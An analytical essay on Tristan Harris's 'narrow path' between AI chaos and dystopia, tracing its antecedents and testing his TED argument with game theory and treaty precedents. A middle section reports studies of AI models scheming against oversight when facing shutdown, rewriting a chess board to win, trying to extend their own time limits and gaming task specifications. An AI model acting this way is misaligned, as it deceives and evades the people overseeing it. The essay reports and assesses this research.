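# Tristan Harris's "narrow path" between AI chaos and AI dystopia

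## Earlier versions of the choice between catastrophe and control, 2019 to 2024

The narrow path is Tristan Harris's name for a course between the chaos that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause if everybody gets its power and the dystopia it could cause if a few companies or governments keep that power to themselves. The best-known version of the idea is his TED talk of April 2025. Its edited text, Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, describes a course "where AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level".

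Harris came to AI late, after working on social media. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he recalled sending colleagues at Google a presentation about how some 50 designers in San Francisco were rewiring everyone's psychological habitat. It spread through the company, and he became a design ethicist there. He later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit, with Aza Raskin, and most people know him from the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The main idea he carried over to AI was about competition. A company that gives up autoplaying video loses users to one that keeps it, so every company keeps it. He sees the same race in AI, where each developer or country cuts corners because it fears a rival will get ahead.

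In January 2023 people inside AI labs phoned Harris and Raskin to warn them about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and about a race they thought was out of control. Harris said on the podcast The Great Simplification that he "wasn't really tracking AI" at the time. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and built a presentation called "The AI Dilemma". They gave it at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and the presentation has since drawn 3.6 million views by the center's count.

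The talk, which The Singju Post also transcribed, set out three rules. The first is that a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities, as when mass-produced cameras led the jurist Louis Brandeis to work out a right to privacy. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates it. These rules explain why developers hurry, but they do not address the choice between spreading power and concentrating it. That half of Harris's argument has a separate history, part of which predates CHT's interest in AI.

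A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behavior, are public. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and it cannot recall the files.

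### Bostrom's black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which covers technology in general, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

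Bostrom's main example is an altered history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments would have ended up confiscating glass and batteries, paying informants and raiding homes.

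From this he draws the hypothesis that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably spot and stop every small group within their borders, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems when national security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

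Bostrom's argument for control starts from the view that more than one person in a million could plausibly belong to the undeterrable residual. In a country of 300 million, that would be more than 300 people, and if each could destroy a city, punishing them afterwards would be useless. The state would have to catch them while they prepared, which would mean watching everyone. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck that streams video and sound to software that looks for suspicious acts. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or under 1% of world output. Because any state that refused to police its people this way would become a haven, he also requires global governance strong enough to bind states.

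Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and does not judge whether the benefits of these measures would outweigh the harms. He also acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. Harris treats dystopia as a danger equal to catastrophe, whereas Bostrom's paper treats it as a possible result of trying to prevent catastrophe.

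The change is reasonable, but it loses some precision. Bostrom's case for drastic control applies only above his threshold, and most of what Harris puts under chaos, such as fraud and deepfakes, falls far below it, though an engineered pandemic might not. The amount of control that the threat of chaos could justify therefore depends heavily on which harms are meant.

### Schmachtenberger's third attractor

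CHT had encountered the pair of outcomes before it turned to AI. In June 2021, its podcast hosted Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which works on collective intelligence and governance. He described civilization as drifting toward two attractors. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends toward from many different starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom.

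The Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) summarised Schmachtenberger's two attractors as oppression and chaos. His example of oppression was China's digital authoritarianism, and his example of chaos was the West, where the state often fails to check the market. He attributed both to rivalry between powers, the erosion of things that society depends on (from the biosphere to people's attention), and technology that speeds up its own improvement. A third attractor would manage global risks without collapsing into oppression or chaos. He thought it had to be the people themselves, thoroughly educated and equipped with humane technology.

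By August 2022, when Schmachtenberger recorded the two-part series *In Search of the Third Attractor* with the media outlet Rebel Wisdom, he was linking the two outcomes causally. According to The Consilience Project's summary (2022), growing technological power leads either to chaotic breakdown or to authoritarian control systems developed in response. If breakdown, or the fear of it, drives people to accept control, then leaving a dangerous technology unchecked is a poor way to protect liberty.

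The proposed remedy is weaker than the diagnosis. An educated public might vote for better rules and resist propaganda, but it does little about Bostrom's 300 people. Harris has also used "third attractor" and "narrow path" almost interchangeably, although an attractor would hold society in place once society came near it, while people can fall off a path at any point.

Harris's borrowing from Schmachtenberger is documented. On its page for the 2021 episode, CHT calls Schmachtenberger a friend and mentor of Harris and says the episode introduces ideas it looks forward to using again. Harris called chaos an "endgame attractor" in the TED talk, and in the 2026 interview he credited the phrase "third attractor" to Schmachtenberger. The interviewer also asked whether he would accept a totalitarian world to avoid human extinction. Harris recognised the question as Bostrom's and offered the narrow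 path in reply. His answer shows that he knew Bostrom's paper by 2026, but not that he was working from it in 2025.

### The corridor between state and society

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson describe a different kind of balance. They argue that liberty survives only where a capable state and an organised society keep each other in check. People lack protection from one another without an effective state, but a state that outgrows society's ability to restrain it becomes despotic. The corridor lies between those conditions, and Acemoglu and Robinson reject the idea that a country can relax once it has entered.

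They call the reason the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. In a passage reproduced in Advisor Perspectives' *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?* (2020), they warn that if society "does not run fast enough" to keep up with the state, a restrained state can quickly turn despotic. But they want the state to keep running too. As a Cato Institute review explains, new problems call for collective action, so the state's capacity grows, and democratic control has to grow with it.

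In the corridor, the state and society can both gain power indefinitely as long as neither gets far ahead of the other, so the corridor is not a midpoint between strong and weak government. On this reading, the narrow path would require both stronger public institutions and stronger checks on them, which is more demanding than a compromise between regulation and freedom.

The historical evidence is less reassuring about speed. According to MIT News, *The Narrow Corridor* places parts of Europe at the entrance to the corridor in 511, when the Frankish king Clovis joined Roman state structures to the assemblies of the Franks. Magna Carta came about 700 years later, and nobody expects to have that long to deal with AI. The book is also about states, while Harris worries at least as much about companies, which don't answer to assemblies.

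Other writers have applied the idea of the corridor to technology. *A Widening Gulf*, a chapter of the book *Plurality*, describes information technologies as squeezing free societies from both sides. It says critics blame some of these technologies, including social media and cryptography, for weakening norms and law enforcement.

### Suleyman's "narrow path"

Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar used the phrase before Harris gave his talk, asking in *The Coming Wave* (2023) whether humanity could find a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and Bhaskar is a writer and publisher.

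They begin with a historical pattern in which almost every important technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. They expect AI and synthetic biology to do the same, putting dangerous abilities within reach of many more people. Containment is the obvious answer, but Suleyman doubts that anyone can achieve it with these technologies. He defines it, in a passage that Rowe (2025) reprinted in *From the Page*, as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. A serious attempt at containment might also require surveillance that would itself be dangerous.

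In an excerpt on the website Principus, Suleyman also writes that the chances of avoiding both "techno-authoritarian dystopia" and "openness-induced catastrophe" shrink over time, as the technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more pervasive.

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, reviewing the book in Issues in Science and Technology (*AI's Wave*, 2024), found Suleyman's argument more convincing than his remedies. Suleyman spends about three-quarters of the book on why containment is not possible, then insists that it must be possible and ends with ten steps toward it, including an Apollo programme for AI safety. The reviewers respond with an old distinction between daunting engineering jobs, such as putting a man on the moon, and tangles of social problems, such as lifting people out of poverty. They think an international safety programme would be the second kind. They also doubt that any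 existing nation or international body could detect and stop dangerous projects worldwide.

Suleyman admits that the "we" in sentences about what we must do does not refer to any group that can act, and he proposes to build one. When Harris calls for "us" to seek a narrow path, the word also refers to no such group.

### Hammond's X-ray glasses

The clearest illustration of the problem comes from Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who told it in a talk in Berkeley in 2024. He went through it again in June 2025 on CHT's podcast, in an episode also titled *The Narrow Path*. Suppose that one morning everyone wakes up with glasses that see through walls and clothes. Hammond describes three possible responses:

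- People change their norms. They give up on privacy and get used to nudity.
- People protect themselves, by retrofitting their homes to block the rays or by wearing leaded underwear.
- The government confiscates the glasses and allows only itself to use them.

He expects some mixture of these. The one thing he rules out is that nothing changes.

Daniel Barcay, Raskin's co-host, then framed the story the way CHT does. If everyone has the glasses, burglars can tell when a house is empty, and the result is chaos. If only the government has them, the result is corruption and state overreach. If people simply adapt, society has to reinvent its norms from scratch. Barcay wanted a narrow path that avoided all three.

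This retelling omits Hammond's useful second response, the lead and copper, which leaves the glasses in people's hands but makes them less harmful. That response already looks much like a narrow path, at least for any technology against which a cheap defence exists. Bostrom's easy bomb is frightening because there may be no such defence. The glasses also do nothing unless someone puts them on, so the story leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system's actions.

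The same conversation contains the most direct evidence of where the TED talk came from. Raskin told Hammond that CHT had borrowed "a little bit" of Hammond's Berkeley talk for it, but did not say which part. He added that he thought Hammond had earlier taken some material on surveillance from "The AI Dilemma". Hammond traced the narrow path to Acemoglu's book. He explained that AI strengthens both state and society, since security agencies can collect and process more data while individuals gain something like the powers of an intelligence agent.

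It is harder to judge whether Suleyman was a source. His wording is closer to Harris's than Acemoglu and Robinson's is, and Harris has called him a friend, so Harris may well have known Suleyman's book. But this does not establish that he took the phrase from it.

### A different plan with the same name

In October 2024, six months before the TED talk, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) set out a plan for dealing with the risk of human extinction from AI. The advocacy group ControlAI calls it "our book" in *Designing the DIP*, a page about its later campaign. The plan targets superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people, which according to *A Narrow Path* nobody knows how to control.

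*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international bodies so that the ban survives rivalry between states and secret projects. In Phase 2, researchers use the time to build a science of intelligence and methods of engineering AI that stays under human control. ControlAI has since turned Phase 0 into a lobbying effort. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it asks citizens to press their lawmakers for domestic measures as a step toward a treaty.

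*A Narrow Path* has some overlap with the position of Harris, who also wants international limits and fears loss of control. But its path runs from present danger to a safe future, and the hazard along the way is extinction. It discusses concentrated power chiefly as a reason for countries to coordinate the response rather than let one country impose it. Phase 0 would place the same restrictions on the most and least trusted laboratories, which would postpone for two decades the question of who should hold the most powerful AI.

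## What Harris argued at TED in April 2025

Harris gave the talk in Vancouver on 9 April 2025, eight years after he had warned a TED audience about social media. The edited text from the Center for Humane Technology is fuller than the version he spoke, and a few of the differences matter. Set out as steps, his argument runs:

1. The likely effects of a technology follow from the incentives of the people who roll it out, and not from the best uses anyone can imagine for it.
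2. AI will confer more power than any earlier technology, because better intelligence speeds up every field of science at once.
3. If everyone gets that power without matching responsibility, the probable result is chaos.
4. If a few companies or states keep it, the probable result is dystopia.
5. Nobody wants either, so society should seek a narrow path on which power comes with responsibility at every level.
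6. All this assumes that people can control AI, and they cannot yet do so reliably.
7. Companies are racing to build it anyway, under incentives that reward shortcuts on safety.
8. The race continues because people believe it is inevitable, when it is only difficult to stop.
9. Once everyone knows that everyone knows the current course is unacceptable, the rational choice is to coordinate on another.

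He concludes that people should spread common knowledge of the danger and commit themselves to finding the narrow path.

### The possible and the probable

Harris calls the best imaginable uses of a technology the "possible" and its likely effects the "probable". With social media, the possible was giving everyone a voice. He says the probable was already obvious in 2017 because the companies earned money by holding people's attention. He blames that business model for addiction, political division and the most anxious generation in living memory, and he thinks different design choices would have prevented the harm.

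Asking who profits from a technology is a sensible way to forecast its effects. But Harris supports the method with only one case, social media, which he picked after his own warning about it had come true. Researchers still dispute how much of young people's distress social media caused. Harris also drops the method when he turns to AI. He derives chaos and dystopia from where power ends up, and returns to incentives only in step 7, to explain the rush to develop AI.

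For step 2, he borrows an image from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who compares future AI to a country of geniuses in a data center. Harris says the Manhattan Project had about 50 Nobel-level scientists for about five years, and AI could supply a million who never sleep. The comparison covers only scientists, but the bomb also needed plutonium or enriched uranium, the obstacle that Bostrom removed in his altered history. AI's power may therefore arrive faster in work done entirely on computers, such as hacking and fraud, than in work that requires building or growing something.

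### Two axes and no path

The horizontal axis of Harris's diagram is "let it rip", which means open-sourcing, deregulating and accelerating AI. Every business and laboratory gets the full benefit, any 16-year-old can download the latest models, and every developing country can have a model trained on its own language and culture. It also brings a flood of deepfakes, more fraud, more hacking of critical infrastructure and new opportunities for people who want to do dangerous things with biology.

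The vertical axis, "lock it down", represents leaving AI to a few trusted organizations under heavy regulation, as with defense companies and dangerous biology labs. Harris grants that this is meant to be safer, but objects that it could concentrate wealth and power to an unprecedented degree and give authoritarian states the means to watch everyone. He asks whom the audience would trust with a million times more power than anybody else.

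In *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, Harris (2025) asked people to picture a "two-by-two axis", with one axis raising the power of individuals and the other that of states and CEOs. Two axes suit quantities that can vary independently, but he treats spreading power and concentrating it as opposites, which a single line could show. He also never says where on the diagram the narrow path lies. On a line, it would be a compromise somewhere in the middle. On a two-dimensional diagram, it could run diagonally, with individuals and institutions both gaining power and checking each other, which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor. His spoken description fits the diagonal slightly better, since each axis raises the power of a different group.

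Harris defines the path by responsibility, but neither axis measures it. He says that "let it rip" produces chaos because the power "is not bound with responsibility", and he fears that a dominant company or state would hold power without being accountable to anyone. Plotting power against responsibility would have served his argument better.

The labels also combine policies that a government could adopt separately. It could permit open-weight models and still hold developers liable for harm, as Harris suggests later in the talk. A company can keep its model on its own servers while facing hardly any regulation. Competition law is a form of regulation meant to prevent concentration, and an unregulated race can end with a single winner. Accepting that open weights are dangerous therefore doesn't by itself justify leaving AI to three licensed companies.

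### If nobody is in control

Chaos and dystopia both depend on who holds AI's power, but if people lose control of AI, nobody holds it. Shifting power between companies and the public does not fix that. Distributing AI widely creates copies that nobody can recall, while concentrating it leaves fewer systems to watch but may make each one more powerful.

Concentration could even bring both dangers together. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for a national race to superintelligence, which assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that such an advantage would require very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop methods of control. If people still managed to control the AI, the project's few leaders would have the same advantage over their own country, making a coup much easier.

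Harris recognizes that controllability is an assumption, but he doesn't revise his argument to account for this. He moves too quickly from chatbots that surprise their users to AI that cannot be controlled, since an unpredictable system can still have a working off switch.

His stronger evidence is that models lie and scheme when they face shutdown or replacement, cheat when they are losing a game, and change their own code to run for longer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews tests of this kind. In the scheming tests, researchers told models to pursue a goal at all costs, then revealed that the developers wanted something else. Some models acted against oversight, which shows that they could do so but not how often they would without that pressure. In a chess test, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, though the researchers' definition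 of hacking also covered moves that were merely unexpected. The code example probably comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), in which an automated research system tried, outside any staged test, to extend its time limit rather than speed up its experiments.

These results support Harris's worry more than they support his description of AI as "a million deceptive, power-seeking, and unstable geniuses". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and none could show that its results would carry over reliably to ordinary use. The reviewers note that responsible researchers may never be able to run tests realistic enough to show this for the most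 dangerous abilities. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that newer models from every frontier company still exploit loopholes in their tasks.

### Inevitable or difficult

Harris says companies are so intent on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work human minds do, that lawsuits and lost jobs matter little to them by comparison. As a sign that they are taking shortcuts, he cites whistleblowers who gave up millions of dollars in stock options to warn the public. He argues that this continues, even though it makes everyone uneasy, because people believe it is inevitable, and that this belief is self-fulfilling. He asks whether the laws of physics would push AI into society if nobody wanted it.

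The laws of physics don't make the AI race inevitable, but people who call it inevitable seldom claim that they do. They mean that no developer or country can stop it alone. Everyone's choices can add up to an outcome nobody wants, and Harris accepts part of this argument in the spoken version of the talk. He says that builders who expect somebody else to go ahead are being rational when they race, but he thinks clarity will change their minds.

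### What common knowledge can change

Whether clarity is enough depends on the payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace toward AGI. The first to arrive gains more than the second. If either accelerates, a shared risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs.

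The table applies their formula to invented numbers. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets 2. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, and a country that races alone has a 75% chance of winning. If both restrain themselves, each can expect 6, the average of the two payoffs. Each cell lists country A's expected payoff first.

| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
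| Both restrain themselves | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A restrains itself, B races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| A races, B restrains itself | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 5 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and common knowledge of the danger does not solve it. Both countries already know every number in the table, and each knows that the other knows, but each still does better by racing.

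When the cost is 3, A prefers restraint if B restrains itself, by 6 to 5, but prefers to race if B races, by 3 to 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is a mutual race, so A has to judge what B will do as well as what B knows. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

The game changes when the shared harm exceeds 2, which is the extra chance of winning that racing brings (25 percentage points) multiplied by the gap between the prizes (8). Harris's claim is therefore half right. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than governments thought can turn the first game into the second, but neither government can learn from that evidence whether the other will keep its word.

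Analysts disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, because a race could end in war, loss of control or the end of democracy even for the winner. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for an agreement to become stable. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

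*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is also hopeful about a moratorium, but one of its scenarios contradicts step 9. In it, both states accept that a race will probably end in ruin, but they race anyway because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when neither has a clear lead. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little technological uncertainty and a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, the paper's formulas make racing the only stable outcome unless the states consider catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. A state gains by pausing while its rival continues only if the ratio is above about 8.9.

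Some experiments support Harris's emphasis on understanding. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarizes a review of such experiments by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who concluded that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma they are in. But they also need reason to believe that others will not defect. Abraham and colleagues think states similarly need ways to verify each other's conduct. Threats of retaliation can sustain restraint over repeated rounds only if each side can detect cheating, and in their model the rounds end when AGI arrives.

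### Three precedents

Harris offers three cases in which clarity about a danger led countries to act. The first is the nuclear test ban, which has had two versions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, relying on their own instruments to monitor one another. They kept testing underground. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, those explosions still released large amounts of harmful material. Alarm about fallout had reduced it, but the arms race continued.

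The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear test explosions. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that the treaty's network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's tests. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. In September 2026, it still lacked ratification by nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

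In the meantime, most countries observe what the Arms Control Association, in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, calls a de facto moratorium. In late 2025 Donald Trump said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume only if Washington did so first, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*. Russia is reasoning like a player in a stag hunt, and this works because each side can detect the other's tests.

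AI is harder to monitor than nuclear testing, because a nuclear explosion sends shock waves through the earth, while AI models are trained in data centers that also serve ordinary businesses. Katzke and Futerman believe that a project to build superintelligence would still stand out because of the energy, equipment and researchers it needed. If they are right, states could police a ban on such projects, but checking for responsibility "at every level" would be a much larger job.

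The second precedent, human germline editing, means changing DNA that children will inherit. In the edited text, Harris says that even the United States and China coordinated to prevent this kind of research. On stage he said only that "we've coordinated on that too", which is easier to defend. The two countries have no treaty on the subject. In 2015, their national science academies and Britain's Royal Society hosted a summit whose organizers called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed, but supported continued laboratory research.

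Each country enforces its own rules on germline editing. In 2018 journalists and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui himself, rather than any inspector, revealed that he had edited the DNA of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison the next year. Countries also gave up fairly little by holding back, since an edited baby gives its country no military or commercial advantage for decades, if ever. A better AI model, by contrast, can start earning money as soon as its developer releases it.

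The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best of the three examples. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every country has since joined. Members report their production and consumption each year, restrict trade with non-members and help poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they found unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so governments had to amend the protocol in 2016 to reduce those too.

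CFCs were an easier problem than AI because a small number of companies made most of them and could sell substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for frontier models that offers the same advantage without the danger. American officials also calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if other countries did little. With AI, restraint is not the better choice in either column of the table.

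Harris concedes in the edited text, though not in the spoken talk, that AI is "much harder to solve than these examples", and adds that people have not really tried. AI is also a different kind of problem, because each of these agreements was to stop a specific activity, whereas Harris wants the rollout of AI to continue under "different incentives". He gives no example of rival countries changing the incentives for a technology they all still want.

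## Disputes over the two dangers and the route between them, 2025 to 2026

In a June 2025 conversation with hosts from the Center for Humane Technology, Sam Hammond disagreed with much of Harris's case. He accepted that AI could lead to chaos or dystopia, but said his first recommendation is always to do whatever it takes to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI.

### Hammond's case for a Western lead

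Hammond started from the Arab Spring, when social media helped people organise against weak governments and some of those states failed. China saw this and took control of its own networks, so he thinks it is now well prepared for a world full of powerful open models. If China also gets far ahead in AI, it could sell other governments tools to watch their citizens. Western companies would sell such tools too, but Hammond hopes theirs would have built-in protections for privacy and civil liberties.

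He expects some kind of surveillance state whoever wins, and said he was not calling that good or bad. Raskin went further and said that AI makes total surveillance inevitable. That concession is awkward for a co-founder of CHT, because pervasive surveillance is a large part of what Harris means by dystopia. If Raskin is right, the narrow path cannot avoid surveillance, and the remaining question is who may watch whom and under what law.

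Raskin's main objection was that beating China helps only if the winner can control what it has built. Engineers have to learn more about how aeroplanes work to build a more powerful one, he argued, but AI companies can build a more powerful model without understanding how it works. Hammond replied that the biggest models were far easier to control than those of two or three years earlier. Raskin pointed out that OpenAI's o3 deceived people more than its predecessors had. Hammond did not think such problems were insurmountable, and he expected basic access controls to solve much of the problem.

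Both could be right about the models, since a system can follow everyday instructions more faithfully than its predecessor and still deceive more often when it has a reason to. Hammond made a stronger point when he said that obedient AI can be dangerous too. His example was a man who has an AI agent harass his former girlfriend without end. Better alignment, meaning success in making AI do what people intend, would not protect her, because the agent is already doing what its owner wants.

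Harris has since answered people who put the Western lead first. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview from October, he said the race changes once each side fears everyone losing more than it fears losing to the other. Raskin had told Hammond nearly the same thing, and Hammond agreed "100%". Hammond said so few organisations can build the most powerful systems that they ought to be able to coordinate, as countries did over nuclear weapons. He did not explain how this fits with his first recommendation, export controls that keep the best chips out of China. Those controls protect the Western lead, but they also give China a reason to doubt that its rival wants a bargain between equals.

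They also disagreed about regulation. Hammond wants closer oversight of AI laboratories, but he also wants to remove many existing rules in other sectors. He thinks laws on healthcare, finance and education will hold AI back more than any law about AI. He worries about institutions that cannot adapt. If everyone has an AI lawyer, lawsuits could overwhelm courts that still employ human stenographers, and private services might take over the courts' work, much as Uber displaced taxi commissions.

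Barcay thought this sounded utopian, and quoted Hammond's own warning that rapid technological change tends to produce utopian movements that end badly. Hammond answered that utopians think they know how things will turn out, whereas he wants pilot projects and quick feedback. That is a fair reply about method, but it does not justify cancelling rules before the pilots have produced results. Hammond's combination of strict rules for laboratories and loose ones for hospitals and banks also doesn't fit anywhere on Harris's diagram.

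Raskin said in his introduction to the episode that uncontrollable chaos would make a move to dystopia even more likely. Schmachtenberger drew the same causal link in 2022.

### Making wide access safer

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month as Harris's talk. They were not answering him, but they reject the kind of choice he describes. They call policies that limit who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation", and expect these to fail because it keeps getting cheaper to build a model of any given ability. They also argue that enforcing such policies would leave everyone dependent on a few companies and exposed to their mistakes.

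Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage that misuse can do. They give the example of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords. A model asked to draft a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, so the recipient's email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. Resilience works well against frequent harms that defenders can learn from, but badly where a single failure could be catastrophic, as with an engineered pandemic. Bostrom's case for control starts from harms of this second kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly because organisations change slowly, but criminals can adopt it without going through an organisation's approval process.

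Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed something similar in 2023 under the name "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. Buterin wants society to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read. Once defence is strong enough, many people can hold powerful tools without anyone having to police them all.

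CHT wants much of this too. Raskin told Hammond that society needed an "Apollo mission" to upgrade its defences, because venture capitalists would not pay for them until it was a little too late. The dispute is over who should have access to dangerous models in the meantime. Buterin's answer depends on speeding up defence separately from attack. In cybersecurity that is often impossible, because a model that finds flaws for people to repair also finds them for attackers. Governments can still speed up the repairs. Buterin does not rely on defence alone if superintelligence is close, and has suggested an emergency limit on computing power.

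### Decentralisation by design

Acemoglu, whose corridor is the basis of Hammond's version of the narrow path, also co-wrote a more basic objection. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticised the goal of building autonomous machines that outperform people at everything. They argued that this goal itself concentrates power, because it rewards putting ever more money into systems that ever fewer people direct. Microsoft, for example, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150. They estimated that this ratio of money to people was roughly that of the Soviet Union's state planning agency in 1975.

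The paper urged funders to support many kinds of technology that help people work together, and named Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as models. It predates Harris's talk by more than three years, but it challenges his diagram, whose two axes represent giving the same kind of AI to different recipients. The problem with the paper's proposal is that general-purpose models now exist and are useful enough that a funder who turns to other projects leaves them to whoever continues developing them.

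Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses concentrated power in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on his blog, Windows on Theory. He accepts that more computing power will keep producing more intelligence and that AI systems will become far more intelligent than people. Since only a few organisations can afford the largest systems, he fears that concentrated power could be the default, but he denies that safety requires it. He notes that there really were Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy years, and real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked at the National Security Agency, yet people later judged that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. He also doubts that centralised means will lead to a decentralised future, and compares them to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

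Barak does not mention Harris, and he was arguing mainly with people who would put a government, a careful laboratory or a benevolent AI in charge. He uses history to warn about restrictions that outlast their reasons, but that warning applies less to a restriction with an end date. He also says little about what to do with a model that is too dangerous to publish today. His proposal to invest in safeguards and measure how well they work is sensible, but somebody would still have to decide when they work well enough.

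Concentration can also mean several things. In Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, software entrepreneur Alex Komoroske replies to OpenAI's Sam Altman. He accepts that a few companies may end up making all the large models because of the cost, but he wants to prevent those companies from also holding everyone's memories and personal data, which would make them hard to leave. People could share the models and keep their data in a private store they could take elsewhere. This would do nothing about a model that helps hackers, but it would weaken one of the main ways a dominant company could become dystopian.

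### Warnings as a distraction

In September 2026 Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption distracts from the harm AI already does, including in war, while the executives get rich.

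Lennard was criticising the executives, and her objection fits Harris less well. He warns of two bad outcomes, with no redemption in either, and he counts fraud and deepfakes as part of the chaos. He has also spent years attacking technology companies' business models. But he sorts harms in his diagram by who holds AI's power, and some of the harms Lennard raises do not depend on that. For example, a data centre uses the same electricity and water whether the model it runs is open or closed.

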